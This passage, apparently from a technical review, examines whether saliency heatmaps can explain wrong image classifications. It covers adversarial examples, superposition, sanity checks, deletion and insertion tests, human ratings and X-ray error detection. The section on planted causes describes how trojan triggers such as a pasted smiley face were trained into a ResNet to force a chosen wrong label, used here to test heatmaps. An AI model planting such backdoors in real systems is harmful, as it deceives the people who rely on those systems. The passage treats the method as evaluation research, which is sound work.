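Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied that some adversarial images exploit no useful feature at all. He built them by searching for alterations that fool one network, f, but not ten others of the same design, f_1 to f_10, which he had trained from different random starting points. The search minimises

L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(f_i, x, true class)

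L is a network's error when the given class is treated as correct. A low total means that f predicts the attacker's class while the other ten networks still predict the true one. Standard attacks on CIFAR-10 images fooled a newly trained network 52.1% of the time. Nakkiran's attacks fooled it 0.8% of the time, although they fooled the network they were designed against 98.6% of the time.

He then repeated the relabelling experiment, giving every image the label of the next class in the list. A network trained on standard attacks got 23.7% of the ordinary test images right, and one trained on his got 2.5%. The second network gave the next class in the list for 75.9% of the test images, so it had learned the false labels and had learned nothing about the real classes from his alterations.

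Nakkiran also devised a task with no hidden patterns to exploit. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as 1, a simple classifier could still be correct after a change of 0.9 to every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet until it had memorised nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 was then enough to alter its prediction on almost every test image.

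Ilyas and colleagues accepted these results and replied that they had never attributed all adversarial images to useful features. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that different networks often misclassify the same adversarial image and even assign it the same wrong class, which is hard to explain if all adversarial images are due to the quirks of one network.

How often each cause occurs seems to depend on the strength of the attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured this by showing each clean image and its attacked version to four other networks that differed from the target only in their random starting points. They took the distance between the four networks' average outputs for the two images and divided it by the typical distance between real images of the two classes. A result near 1 means that the other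 networks also react as if the class had changed, and a result near 0 means that they hardly react. Counting results below 0.05 as flaws of the attacked network, they found the following on CIFAR-10:

| Largest change to any pixel value | Share of successful attacks that exploit a flaw |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% |
| 3/255 | 32.3% |
| 5/255 | 10.4% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% |

At 1/255, raising the cut-off from 0.01 to 0.10 raises the share from 23.1% to 64.3%, and Crawford and colleagues expect a continuous range between the two causes. The figures also don't apply to larger photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values, so changing each by 1/255 in the linear example would move the score by 0.12, compared with 5.9 for the larger photograph.

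An error caused by a flaw has no pattern to describe. A good explanation would be that the error depends on this network's particular weights, supported by evidence that retrained copies classify the image correctly. Small disturbances to the image can also hint that a flaw is the cause. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, rotated and recoloured images attacked by Nakkiran's method, 85.7% went back to their original class, whereas 95.1% of images attacked in the standard way kept the wrong class. A heatmap could still be faithful to the flawed computation, but the highlighted pixels would contain nothing like an aircraft for a user to find.

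### Features that overlap inside the network

A network might also fail because of how it stores ordinary features. Each layer describes an image with a fixed number of values, but a network can represent more features than that by giving each one a direction in the space of those values and letting the directions overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It works because few features are active in any one image, so the overlaps rarely cause problems, but activating one feature still slightly activates every feature it overlaps with.

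Suppose the direction for "airliner" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 unrelated features, such as kinds of fur and grass. Raising one of them by 0.2 adds 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02, to the airliner reading, which is small enough that the network can learn to ignore it. An attacker who raises all 50 by 0.2 adds 1 to the reading.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks whose features they knew. They derived the best alteration for moving an image from class j to class k:

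δ_i ∝ v_i · (v_k − v_j)

Here δ_i is the change to input i, v_i is the direction in which the network stores that input, and v_j and v_k are the directions of the two classes. Standard attacks found almost the same changes as predicted. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation, the match was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the network had as many dimensions as classes and stored the classes without overlap, 1,000 attempts at each attack strength produced no adversarial example.

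They also passed the ten CIFAR-10 classes of a vision transformer through a layer of 10, 5, 3 or 2 dimensions. Attacks succeeded more easily as the layer narrowed, even after accounting for the drop in ordinary accuracy from 81% to 54%. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that the attack formula alone does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability, because in a linear layer the same formula gives the best alteration whether or not the directions overlap. The stronger evidence is that attacks failed once the overlap was removed. Stevinson and colleagues also found a network for modular arithmetic that stored its features without overlap and was still vulnerable, so superposition can't be the only cause.

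Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They counted active features in a ResNet trained on ImageNet using a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that splits a layer's activity into many separate features. In the last layer, clean images activated 126 features on average, while images attacked in many small steps activated 351. This is consistent with an attack that slightly changes many features at once. However, a one-step attack raised the count only to 128.

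Gorton and Lewis also report that adversarial training, in which a network trains on attacked images with their correct labels, reduces superposition. They could not measure superposition directly in the ResNet, so they inferred it from how well the autoencoder reconstructed the network's activity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* objects that other factors might affect that measure. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, used a different measure and found that adversarial training can increase the number of features while making a network more robust. In their experiments, the number of features rose when the task was simple and the network had spare capacity, and fell when the task was hard or the network was small.

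The three accounts may describe the same events at different levels. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, gave a toy network 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, with the weak ones representing non-robust features. After adversarial training, the network had dropped exactly the 70 weak features, which left less overlap among the rest. The result is this clear partly because Elimadi made the strong features 30 times as large as the weak ones, and features in natural images are not so clearly divided.

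If overlap caused the airliner error, a good explanation would list the features the attacker nudged and how much each one added to the airliner score. Many might be ordinary features of fur or background, so a faithful heatmap could highlight patches of dog and wall that contain nothing resembling an aircraft. Identifying the features would require probing the network's inner layers.

### Maps that flatter and maps that make no sense

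On all three accounts, a faithful map of the airliner prediction might look senseless. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that as long as models rely on non-robust features, explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. They add that methods designed to favour tidy explanations hide features the model uses. In their view, the remedy has to begin with training, because changing the heatmap doesn't change the model's reliance on those features.

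The user cannot tell from a map's appearance alone whether it correctly explains the error. A map for "airliner" that neatly covers the dog suggests that the network at least used the right part of the picture and made an understandable mistake. If the attack worked through a faint pattern spread across the whole photograph, that map makes the network look more reasonable than it was. A map of scattered specks makes the network look absurd, which may be accurate, but a faulty method could produce the same specks.

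Some made-up numbers show how little the appearance settles. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that a method is faithful or that it merely outlines objects whatever the class. On attacked images, a faithful map might cover the dog 20% of the time and the outlining method might do so 90% of the time. If the map covers the dog, the probability that the method is faithful falls from 50% to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 18%

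A sensible-looking map is then more suspicious than a senseless one. Now suppose that a broken method always produces specks and a faithful method produces them 80% of the time. Seeing specks lowers the probability that the method is faithful only from 50% to 44%, so the user learns almost nothing. Better evidence has to come from tests that do not depend on how the map looks.

The dilemma is much milder for ordinary mistakes. In the jay's case, a map that highlighted the wetland would be plausible and probably faithful, because a person can see why wetland might suggest a heron.

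### The case for a blank map

The software could return a blank map for "airliner", or the words "no visible evidence". Either would stop users from reading a reason into a red patch. Wagner and colleagues already treated an empty explanation as reasonable for classes that a network had not predicted.

For a class that the network predicted, a blank map would usually be false. The airliner score rose above the boxer score because somebody changed particular pixel values. In the linear example, those changes contributed 5.9 in total, whereas a blank map would put the total at 0. A uniform map looks nearly as empty, but it correctly shows that the contributions are spread evenly. A blank class activation map also already means that no region counted in favour of the class. If software also showed a blank map when people couldn't recognise the evidence, users couldn't distinguish an attack that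 had greatly raised the score from an image on which every score was low.

A blank map would be the right answer to a question outside the original four: what in this picture would give a person a reason to say "airliner"? That answer can't be computed from the pixels, weights and scores, because they don't record what people accept as a reason. Somebody has to look at the picture, and two people may disagree about what they see.

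"No visible evidence" works better as a separate note beside the map, though not in every case. It would be a useful warning on an image of random noise that a network had classified as an animal. It would be wrong for the jay, because the bird's surroundings do suggest a heron. The note would not appear when an attack changes the prediction from one dog breed to another, so its absence would not mean that the prediction was sound.

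*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026), a study of errors by language models, uses a more limited label, "No Clue from Input Attribution", when a heatmap over the input text does not reveal the failure. The paper then traces influence through the model's internal states, but a substantial share of the failures on a set of mathematics problems stayed unexplained even after this step. The label means only that the heatmap did not explain the error, which may still have a cause elsewhere in the model. A comparable report on the airliner prediction would give the probability of 0.9999, show the map with its raw values, and state that a viewer found no aircraft in the highlighted regions and that the cause is still unknown.

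## Testing a heatmap when there is no object to compare it with

Researchers usually score a heatmap by comparing it with a hand-drawn outline of the object. A common measure is intersection over union (IOU), which is the area shared by the highlighted region and the outline, divided by the total area they cover together. An IOU of 1 is a perfect match, and many researchers count anything above 0.5 as a success. The measure still works when a network mistakes a French horn for a cornet, because there is an instrument to outline. But the boxer photograph contains no airliner to outline. Using the dog's outline instead would give a map a high score for covering the dog, even if the dog had nothing to do with the prediction.

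An outline of the object can be the wrong standard for a heatmap even when the prediction is correct. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) gives the example of a network that detects baseball bats by looking for a hitter and a glove. A faithful map would highlight the hitter and the glove, and would score close to zero against an outline of the bat. The outline marks where a person expects the evidence to be, so overlap with it measures the map's plausibility.

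Other tests check two things that should be true of a faithful map. It should change when the network changes, and altering its highest-ranked pixels should change the class score. It makes sense to start by changing the network, because that check takes little work and may rule a method out. Neither test can prove a map right, so it also helps to know how the method performs on errors whose cause was planted deliberately.

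### Does the map depend on the network?

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed replacing the network's learned weights with random ones:

1. Compute the map for the chosen class with the trained network.
2. Randomise the weights of the top layer and compute the map again for the same class.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue to the bottom, computing a new map each time.
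4. Measure how similar each new map is to the first.

A network with random weights has learned nothing about aircraft, so if its map for "airliner" looks the same as the trained network's map, the map can't explain what the trained network did. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on Inception v3 with ImageNet photographs and on smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Randomising the weights changed plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps, but not maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, however many layers the researchers randomised. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. An edge detector, which uses no network, produced images strikingly similar to the maps from the methods that failed.

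Selvaraju and colleagues used Guided Grad-CAM to argue that unreasonable-looking predictions have reasonable explanations. The fine detail in their maps may have come from edges in the photographs rather than from what VGG-16 had learned.

Whether a method passes depends partly on how the user measures similarity. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. A rank correlation that ignored plus and minus signs also stayed high, but one that kept them dropped to zero almost at once. Grad-CAM passed visual inspection, but its maps on Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals in structural similarity (SSIM) as those of the two failing methods, perhaps because all coarse, smooth maps score as similar on SSIM.

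A heatmap that correctly divides up the class score can also fail a test that randomizes the weights, if all the activity is in one cell of the grid. This was the case in the toy network with four identical heatmaps. Giving each feature map a new random weight makes the total in that cell either positive or negative. If it is positive, the software scales it to the same red as before, and if it is negative, ReLU turns it blank. The heatmap would therefore look unchanged about half the time, even though it is correct for both networks.

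Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, make a general objection of this kind. The task on which somebody trained the network also determines the images used for the test. An image of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network and a random one may both yield a map of the digit without any fault in the heatmap method. They therefore average the difference between the two maps over several tasks that the same image could belong to:

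Λ(x) = Σ_t [ S(x; M_t) − S(x; M′) ] · Pr(T = t | X = x)

Here S(x; M) is the heatmap of image x for network M, M_t is a network trained on task t, M′ is a random network, and the last term is the probability of task t given x. Adebayo and colleagues in effect used only the ordinary task for each set of images.

For other tasks, Yona and Greenfeld trained a network to detect whether half of a digit was missing, and others to name either a digit or a shape placed beside it. They also joined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and fine-tuned a ResNet-18 to name only the object from the first of two groups of classes. It reached about 77% accuracy. In their examples, plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network. Maps from a random network, and from the same network before fine-tuning, gave positive values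 to both halves.

So guided backpropagation can depend on the network. How much is unclear, because Yona and Greenfeld tested only two methods and present most of their results as example images. Adebayo and colleagues' finding of no change also still applies to an ordinary ImageNet classifier and a photograph of one centred object. In that situation, a failed test is a good reason to distrust the map, but not to reject the method everywhere. It is better to run the test on a picture with several objects, such as the dog and the cat, because the map can shift from one object to another.

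Passing the test shows only that the weights affect the map. Grad-CAM passes, yet it highlighted the strip of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had prevented their network from using. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the requirement may be too weak to distinguish between existing methods, since both methods they tested met it on the new tasks.

A complementary check changes something that makes no difference to the network's output, so that the map should stay the same. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added a fixed amount m to the input and corrected the first layer's biases to compensate:

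b₂ = b₁ − w · m

The first layer then computes w · (x + m) + b₂, which equals w · x + b₁, so all later values and predictions are unchanged. They tried this on a network for handwritten digits by shifting the pixel values from [0, 1] to [−1, 0]. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but the product of gradient and input did not, because it multiplies the gradient by the shifted input.

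Integrated gradients failed with a reference image of zeros and passed with one filled with the darkest pixel value. When the researchers added an image of a checkered box instead of a constant, both references failed and the box appeared in the heatmap. Anyone who uses integrated gradients on a suspect prediction should therefore try more than one reference image and report them all.

A class activation map passes the shift test automatically, since the two networks have the same feature maps and final weights. Passing therefore doesn't show whether the map locates the cause of an error. Guided backpropagation also passes this test, although it failed the weight randomisation test of Adebayo and colleagues, so passing one test doesn't mean a method will pass the other.

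### Deleting and inserting pixels

The deletion test removes pixels in the order the map ranks them and records how fast the class score falls. The insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the original pixels in the same order. Researchers usually summarize each curve by the area under it, which for a good map should be small for deletion and large for insertion. Neither test needs an outline of an object, so both can be run for "airliner", but the result depends on choices that papers often barely mention when they report scores.

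The curve should plot the score of the class that the map explains, whether that is the predicted class or the true one. For a contrastive map, it should plot the difference between the two classes' scores. When the aim is to repair a wrong classification, *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) emphasises the highest score reached at any point during insertion rather than the area under the whole curve. This suits the search for a part of the image from which the network would have answered correctly, regardless of how the score changes as the rest of the image is restored.

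Most published curves plot the softmax probability, which is a poor choice for a very confident error. At a probability of 0.9999, the airliner score exceeds the combined strength of its rivals by

ln(0.9999 / 0.0001) ≈ 9.2

If deletion removes half of that lead, the probability is still 99%, so a map that found half of the evidence would look worthless on the probability curve. Plotting the class scores instead avoids this.

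Deleting a pixel means replacing it with something else, and no replacement is neutral. Grey or pale blue squares might even raise the airliner score if the network associates plain areas with sky. Englebert and colleagues concede that their partly deleted images are unlikely to resemble natural ones, and they fill the deleted areas from a blurred copy of the picture to reduce the problem. Zhang and colleagues also insert pixels into a blurred image, and argue that this keeps the test closer to real photographs. On an adversarial image, though, blurring any region can damage the attack, so the airliner score may fall even if the map highlighted the wrong region.

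*Back to the Baseline* (2025) found a general conflict between removing information and keeping images within the training distribution. The replacements that removed information most effectively also pushed images out of the distribution fastest, and no existing replacement did both. Insertion has a similar problem because its starting image is already out of distribution. The best-scoring maps return the network to familiar inputs in the fewest steps, which may have little to do with why it made the prediction.

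A case study of breast MRI scans shows how much the replacement can matter. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) trained a vision transformer to sort scans into no lesion, benign and malignant, and tested its heatmaps on 116 scans. They deleted patches in four ways. Three painted over the patch with a value far below the normal range ("black"), a value far above it ("white"), or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, needs no replacement because it stops the transformer from using the patch in any of its calculations. The table gives the average area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient Attention Rollout and Grad-SAM combine a transformer's attention weights with gradients.

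| Order of deletion | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method did about as well as a random order. Poolpol and colleagues think the black patches were so unlike real scans that they disrupted the network regardless of their order. With attention masking, the best methods beat the random order by a wide margin.

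Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement. Their table supports a weaker claim, because mainly the top two methods change places and their confidence intervals overlap. The collapse under black masking is the more important result. A user who tested only Grad-CAM with black patches would get 0.347 and might think it a decent score, although a random order gets 0.355. The study covers a single task and a network with only 57% accuracy. Attention masking also works only on transformers, and convolutional networks have no equally clean way to ignore a patch.

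*EvalAttAI* (2023) notes that insertion and deletion appear to contradict each other, so they may not measure the same thing. The benchmark in *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) contains a clear example. The averages below are for ImageNet, with zero as the replacement value.

| Method | VGG-16, insertion | VGG-16, deletion | ResNet-50, insertion | ResNet-50, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
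| Integrated gradients | 0.098 | 0.039 | 0.154 | 0.065 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.102 | 0.563 | 0.139 |
| Direct search for a high insertion score | 0.729 | 0.185 | 0.849 | 0.207 |

Integrated gradients did best on deletion and worst on insertion of the methods compared. One likely reason is that its highest-ranked pixels are scattered. Blanking scattered pixels damages the whole picture, and showing only those pixels gives the network nothing it can use. Reporting only one of the two tests can therefore make the same map look very good or very bad.

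The last row comes from an experiment designed to expose a flaw in the test. Zhang and McMillan wrote a program that searches for the pixel order with the highest insertion score. It beat every other method on insertion, but it had the worst deletion scores on ImageNet, and its maps were noisy and fragmented.

To find out why, they looked inside the network. For each unmasked image they identified the feature maps that supported the prediction, switching them off one at a time until the class probability had fallen by half. They then repeated the insertion test with those feature maps still switched off:

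ρ = insertion score without the supporting feature maps / ordinary insertion score

If a map ranks pixels by their role in the original prediction, switching off the feature maps used in that prediction should lower its insertion score, giving a low ρ. For Grad-CAM, ρ was 0.388 on VGG-16 and 0.433 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.793 and 0.822 for the direct search. Most of the direct search's high score therefore came from computation that the original prediction did not need. Switching off the same number of random feature maps barely changed the score for any method (ρ of about 0.995), so Grad-CAM's drop was not simply due to damaging the network.

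The search could also make convolutional networks predict the requested class from an entirely black image for 92.8% to 100% of classes. Wagner and colleagues had found the same weakness in undefended mask searches, and Zhang and McMillan use a similar remedy, blocking any search step that would push a neuron further from its output on the original image. The strictest version of this rule reduced successes on black images to 0.1% and kept a higher insertion score on VGG-16 than Grad-CAM (0.512). Another version had an acceptable ρ of 0.424 on VGG-16 but still produced the requested class from a black image 95.2% of the time, so neither check is enough by itself.

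ρ also has limits, which Zhang and McMillan acknowledge. Switching feature maps off can put a network into an unnatural state, and there is no value of ρ below which a map counts as faithful. On a vision transformer, a version of the measure based on image patches failed to separate the direct search from two respectable methods.

For an adversarial image, the feature maps that support "airliner" include those the attacker activated, so a low ρ would mean only that the heatmap depends on the same computation that produced the error.

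### Restoring the clean pixels

When the clean version of an adversarial image is available, the test can restore pixels to their clean values instead of blacking them out. This directly tests why the model's answer changed, but it can still fail completely to distinguish a good heatmap from a bad one.

Take the linear classifier with 150,528 pixel values again, and let the margin be the airliner score minus the dog score. Suppose that the margin is −4 for the clean image, so the classifier predicts "dog". The attack adds 5.9 and brings the margin to 1.9, which changes the prediction to "airliner". If somebody restores a fraction p of the values, the margin becomes

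1.9 − 5.9p

It drops below zero once p exceeds 1.9/5.9, or 32.2%. (These figures are illustrative arithmetic, not a published result.) Restoring any 32.3% of the values is enough, because each one carries the same share of the attack. Restoring them in the heatmap's order, in reverse order or at random therefore produces the same straight line and the same area. The answer returns to "dog" whether a user restores the top third of the ranking or the bottom third, so success with the top third is not evidence that the map has found the cause.

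The ordinary deletion test would separate the maps in this example, but for a different reason. If a pixel has a value of 0.9 and a weight of 0.01, replacing it with mid-grey (0.5) lowers the airliner score by 0.004, about a hundred times the 0.00004 that the attack added there. The test therefore favours maps that rank the picture's own content well. Such a ranking helps explain why the airliner score is high, but the attack has little effect on the test result.

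Now suppose the attacker had put the whole 5.9 into five pixels, 1.18 in each. Restoring any two of them would change the answer. With a map that ranked those five first, this would take two of the image's 50,176 pixels, whereas restoring pixels in random order would take a third of the image on average. The random order needs about a third in both examples, so only comparing the map's order with it shows whether the cause is localized.

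Every deletion, insertion or restoration curve should come with perhaps a hundred curves made by changing regions of the image in random order. These regions should be blocks as large as the cells of the map, because removing scattered single pixels damages an image differently.

If the map does no better than the random orders, either the map is poor or the cause is spread out. One way to tell which is to restore each block alone and rank the blocks by their measured effect. If even this ranking hardly beats a random order, no heatmap could have done much better. The ranking is only a guide, because blocks may interact in a real network.

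Published experiments come close to this test but do not run it. Xu and colleagues undid an attack in one region at a time, which ranks the regions by measured effect, but they did not use that ranking to score heatmaps by restoring regions cumulatively. *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2022) builds intermediate images by adding 0%, 20% and so on, up to 100%, of the alteration to the clean image. This weakens the alteration everywhere at once, so it measures how strong an attack must be but not where it acts.

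*Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) calculates how much each region of an image contributes to an attack. The contributions resembled the amount of change in each region when the attack limited the total size of the alteration, but not when it limited the change to each pixel value. Showing where the pixels changed therefore cannot replace measuring the effect of those changes. The paper also splits alterations into groups of pixels that worked together, and these groups did not match anything recognisable in the image.

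*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) describes a method that learns a mask by searching for the region whose removal most reduces the predicted class's score. Applied to 5,000 adversarial images, the masks restored the label the network had given the clean image 40.64% of the time. This result is hard to interpret as evidence for the heatmaps without the figure for random masks of the same size, because random disturbances can also undo an attack.

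### Errors with a planted cause

Since nobody knows what caused the airliner prediction, some researchers create errors whose cause they know. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, did this with trojans, faults deliberately trained into a network so that a certain trigger produces a certain wrong answer. They pasted a small picture, such as a smiley face, into one in every 3,000 training images and changed the label. Afterwards, a ResNet-50 classified almost any photograph containing a smiley face as "bullfrog". The four trojans of this type worked on 92% to 98% of test images.

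The trigger covers a square of 64 by 64 pixels at a known position, so a heatmap can be checked against that position even though the picture contains no bullfrog. Casper and colleagues ran 16 heatmap methods on 100 such images, with a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, and calculated the correlation between each map and the true position of the trigger. Only occlusion, which covers one patch at a time, consistently beat the edge detector they included for comparison. Plain gradients and four other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, and the remaining ten, including guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not. Ordinary Grad-CAM was not among the 16.

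An earlier analysis of the same kind of experiment used the average difference between the map and the answer key instead of the correlation. By that measure, most methods usually beat the edge detector, but all except occlusion almost always lost to a blank map. Losing to a blank map doesn't make a map uninformative. The trigger covers only 8.2% of the image, so a blank map has an average error of 0.082. A map with the value 1 on the trigger and 0.1 everywhere else would locate the cause perfectly but have a larger error, 0.092. The blank map is still a useful control for a measure that counts every stray highlight as error.

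Kim and colleagues went further and controlled the rule a network used to reach its answer. Their images are black, 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. They chose the labels to train each network to follow one of seven rules. Two rules were simple and used one object, such as "answer 1 if the large box is present". Five were complex, such as "answer 1 if both boxes are present", or "use the letter if the small box is present, and otherwise the large box". The researchers verified each rule on new images that differed in only one object.

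The study tested 10 leading methods. For the simple rules, most did reasonably well on average, although they highlighted the relevant object less when irrelevant ones were also in view. For the complex rules, no method reached an average IOU of 0.5. On a second measure, the share of the map's total that falls on the right objects, integrated gradients and two related methods averaged just over one half, and Grad-CAM fell further behind. The maps often highlighted every object in the image, so a user could not have told which rule the network followed. The methods also did worse on complex rules than on simple ones when tested with VGG-16 and AlexNet.

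Results worsened further when the researchers replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. With these backgrounds, every method was far from the threshold in the hardest cases, even for the simple rules. Kim and colleagues suggest treating the scores on black backgrounds as a rough upper limit for realistic images.

Some of these failures are less attributable to the method than others. Under the rule "answer 1 if both boxes are present", an image with one box gets the answer 0 because the other box is missing, so the answer key for that image has no object to highlight.

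Success on either benchmark is only weak evidence that a method will work on an alteration spread over the whole image. A trigger patch is compact, and covering it removes the entire cause. The rules of Kim and colleagues are complex, but both boxes together occupy only 116 of 4,096 pixels. In the linear example, by contrast, a 16 by 16 square carries 1/196 of the attack, so undoing the attack there would lower the airliner score by only 5.9/196, or 0.03. Covering the square with grey could easily change the score by more than that in either direction. Casper and colleagues also warn that occlusion struggles with small features, large features and sets of features.

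A good result on a planted patch is thus a fair reason to use a method on the few-pixel attacks described earlier, or on an error caused by one misleading object, but it is little evidence that the method will work on the airliner. A poor result is more informative, since a method that misses a smiley face covering a twelfth of the picture is unlikely to find a cause that nobody can see.

A trojan without a location would be closer to the airliner, and Casper and colleagues built four. They repainted whole photographs in the texture of jellybeans, wood grain, elephant skin or a jaguar's coat, and the network then gave the planted answer for 82% to 100% of test images. They did not use these style trojans to test heatmaps. Doing so would have required a different measure, because the correct map would cover the whole image evenly, and correlation with a uniform map is undefined. *Explaining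 AI-Image Detection* (2026) addresses the same problem in a practical task, detecting computer-generated images, where the evidence is a statistical texture throughout the picture. The paper limits its negative conclusion about heatmaps to this task. It adds that deleting a region to test such a map is suspect, because the altered image no longer resembles those the detector was trained to judge.

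### Asking people whether the map justifies the error

Some researchers ask people to judge explanations of mistakes. Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, showed participants photographs of animals that a VGG-16 network had misclassified, each with two heatmaps, one for the true class and one for the predicted class. Participants rated their agreement that the maps justified the mistake from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). Each survey had 24 questions and received about 20 to 25 responses from people who knew machine learning but had no experience with explanation methods.

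The average ratings for nine methods ranged from 3.11 for integrated gradients to 3.38 for GradientSHAP, with Grad-CAM at 3.22. On this scale 3 means "neither agree nor disagree", so on average the participants were close to indifferent about all nine. Individual ratings varied far more than the averages, with standard deviations above 1.

Samuel and colleagues call this quality reliability because, they argue, a reliable method should give justifiable explanations even for errors. But the participants did not know what the network had used, so they could only judge plausibility, meaning whether the highlighted regions seemed like a sensible reason to confuse the two animals.

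Another part of the same study supports this reading. Participants saw the maps for the network's four most probable classes and had to pick the one for the true class. They succeeded 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM and 23.7% with FullGrad, which combines gradients from all the layers. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Yet FullGrad came second for justifying mistakes, with a score of 3.36. People can evidently find a map convincing even when they can't tell which class it is for.

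A control would make the ratings easier to interpret. Researchers could show some participants the map for an unrelated class, or a map from a network with random weights, and label it "predicted class". If the ratings stayed at 3.2, they would reflect the participants' willingness to find a reason for whatever map they were shown.

### What to report with the map

Anyone who presents a heatmap of a wrong prediction should state:

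- the explained class, the predicted class and, if known, the true class, with the score of each;
- the method, the layer, any reference image, and the map's highest and lowest values before rescaling;
- how far the map changed when the network's weights were random, and the measure of similarity;
- deletion and insertion curves, with the quantity plotted and at least two replacement values;
- the range of curves from random orders, using blocks of the same size as the map's cells;
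- for an adversarial image, the curve for restoring clean pixels, or a note that no clean image exists;
- whether the method has found planted causes, and whether those causes were compact or spread out;
- who judged the highlighted region, and whether they knew the predicted class before they looked.

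## Using heatmaps to catch errors on unfamiliar inputs

Hospitals and companies that use image classifiers often want heatmaps to help people catch errors, even if the maps don't explain them. They hope that a reader who sees the map beside a prediction will notice when it highlights the wrong place. Suppose a network trained at one hospital reports pneumonia on a chest X-ray from another, and the heatmap highlights a metal marker beside the patient's shoulder. A radiologist could reject that prediction without knowing anything about networks. The network might also report high confidence, in which case only the heatmap would warn her. The case for this safeguard is strongest on unfamiliar inputs, where a network may rely on features that a person would easily recognise as irrelevant.

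Chapagai and colleagues note that international guidance on trustworthy AI in health care lists explainability among its six principles. They also cite a randomised study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm done by a biased model. For heatmaps to work as a safeguard, wrong predictions must have odd-looking maps more often than correct ones do. The maps must also add information beyond the network's confidence score, which every classifier already provides.

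### Noticing a change and noticing an error

Heatmaps might reveal that a hospital's images have changed as a group, or that a particular prediction is wrong. The group change is much easier to detect, because averaging over many images can reveal a difference too small to matter for any single image.

Suppose some measure of the heatmaps averages 1.6 at the old hospital and 1.5 at the new one, with a standard deviation of 0.3 among the maps at each hospital. With 1,000 images from each hospital, the gap between the averages is about seven times its standard error, so a monitoring program would detect it easily. But if the values are normally distributed and we pick one image at random from each hospital, the image from the new hospital will have the lower value only 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

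Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss any errors on familiar images and flag unfamiliar ones that the network classified correctly. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022), a benchmark of confidence scores, concludes that how well a score detects out-of-distribution inputs is not a reliable guide to how well it detects misclassifications. None of the more advanced scores it tested consistently beat the plain softmax probability. A test of whether heatmaps catch errors therefore has to compare them with confidence scores on the same errors.

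### Chest X-rays from three sites

Chapagai and colleagues made that comparison with a DenseNet-121 (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer, both trained on X-rays from the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both models on 21,834 other X-rays from the same centre, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each decision concerned one X-ray and one finding, such as an enlarged heart, which gave 303,768 decisions per model. A model flagged a finding when the finding's class score exceeded a threshold tuned at NIH. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site.

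To express in a number whether a map highlights a sensible place, the researchers outlined the lungs and heart by software and widened the outline slightly into a single chest region. They then computed what they call anatomical enrichment:

E = (share of the heatmap's total inside the chest region) / (share of the image that the region covers)

If the chest covers 50% of the image and contains 80% of the heatmap's total, E is 1.6. A uniform map has an E of 1. Dividing by the region's share of the image corrects for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

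They specified three hypotheses in advance:

- Maps for the same finding are less concentrated on the chest at a new hospital.
- Maps for wrong flags are less concentrated on the chest than maps for correct ones.
- Adding enrichment to the model's confidence improves the detection of errors at new hospitals.

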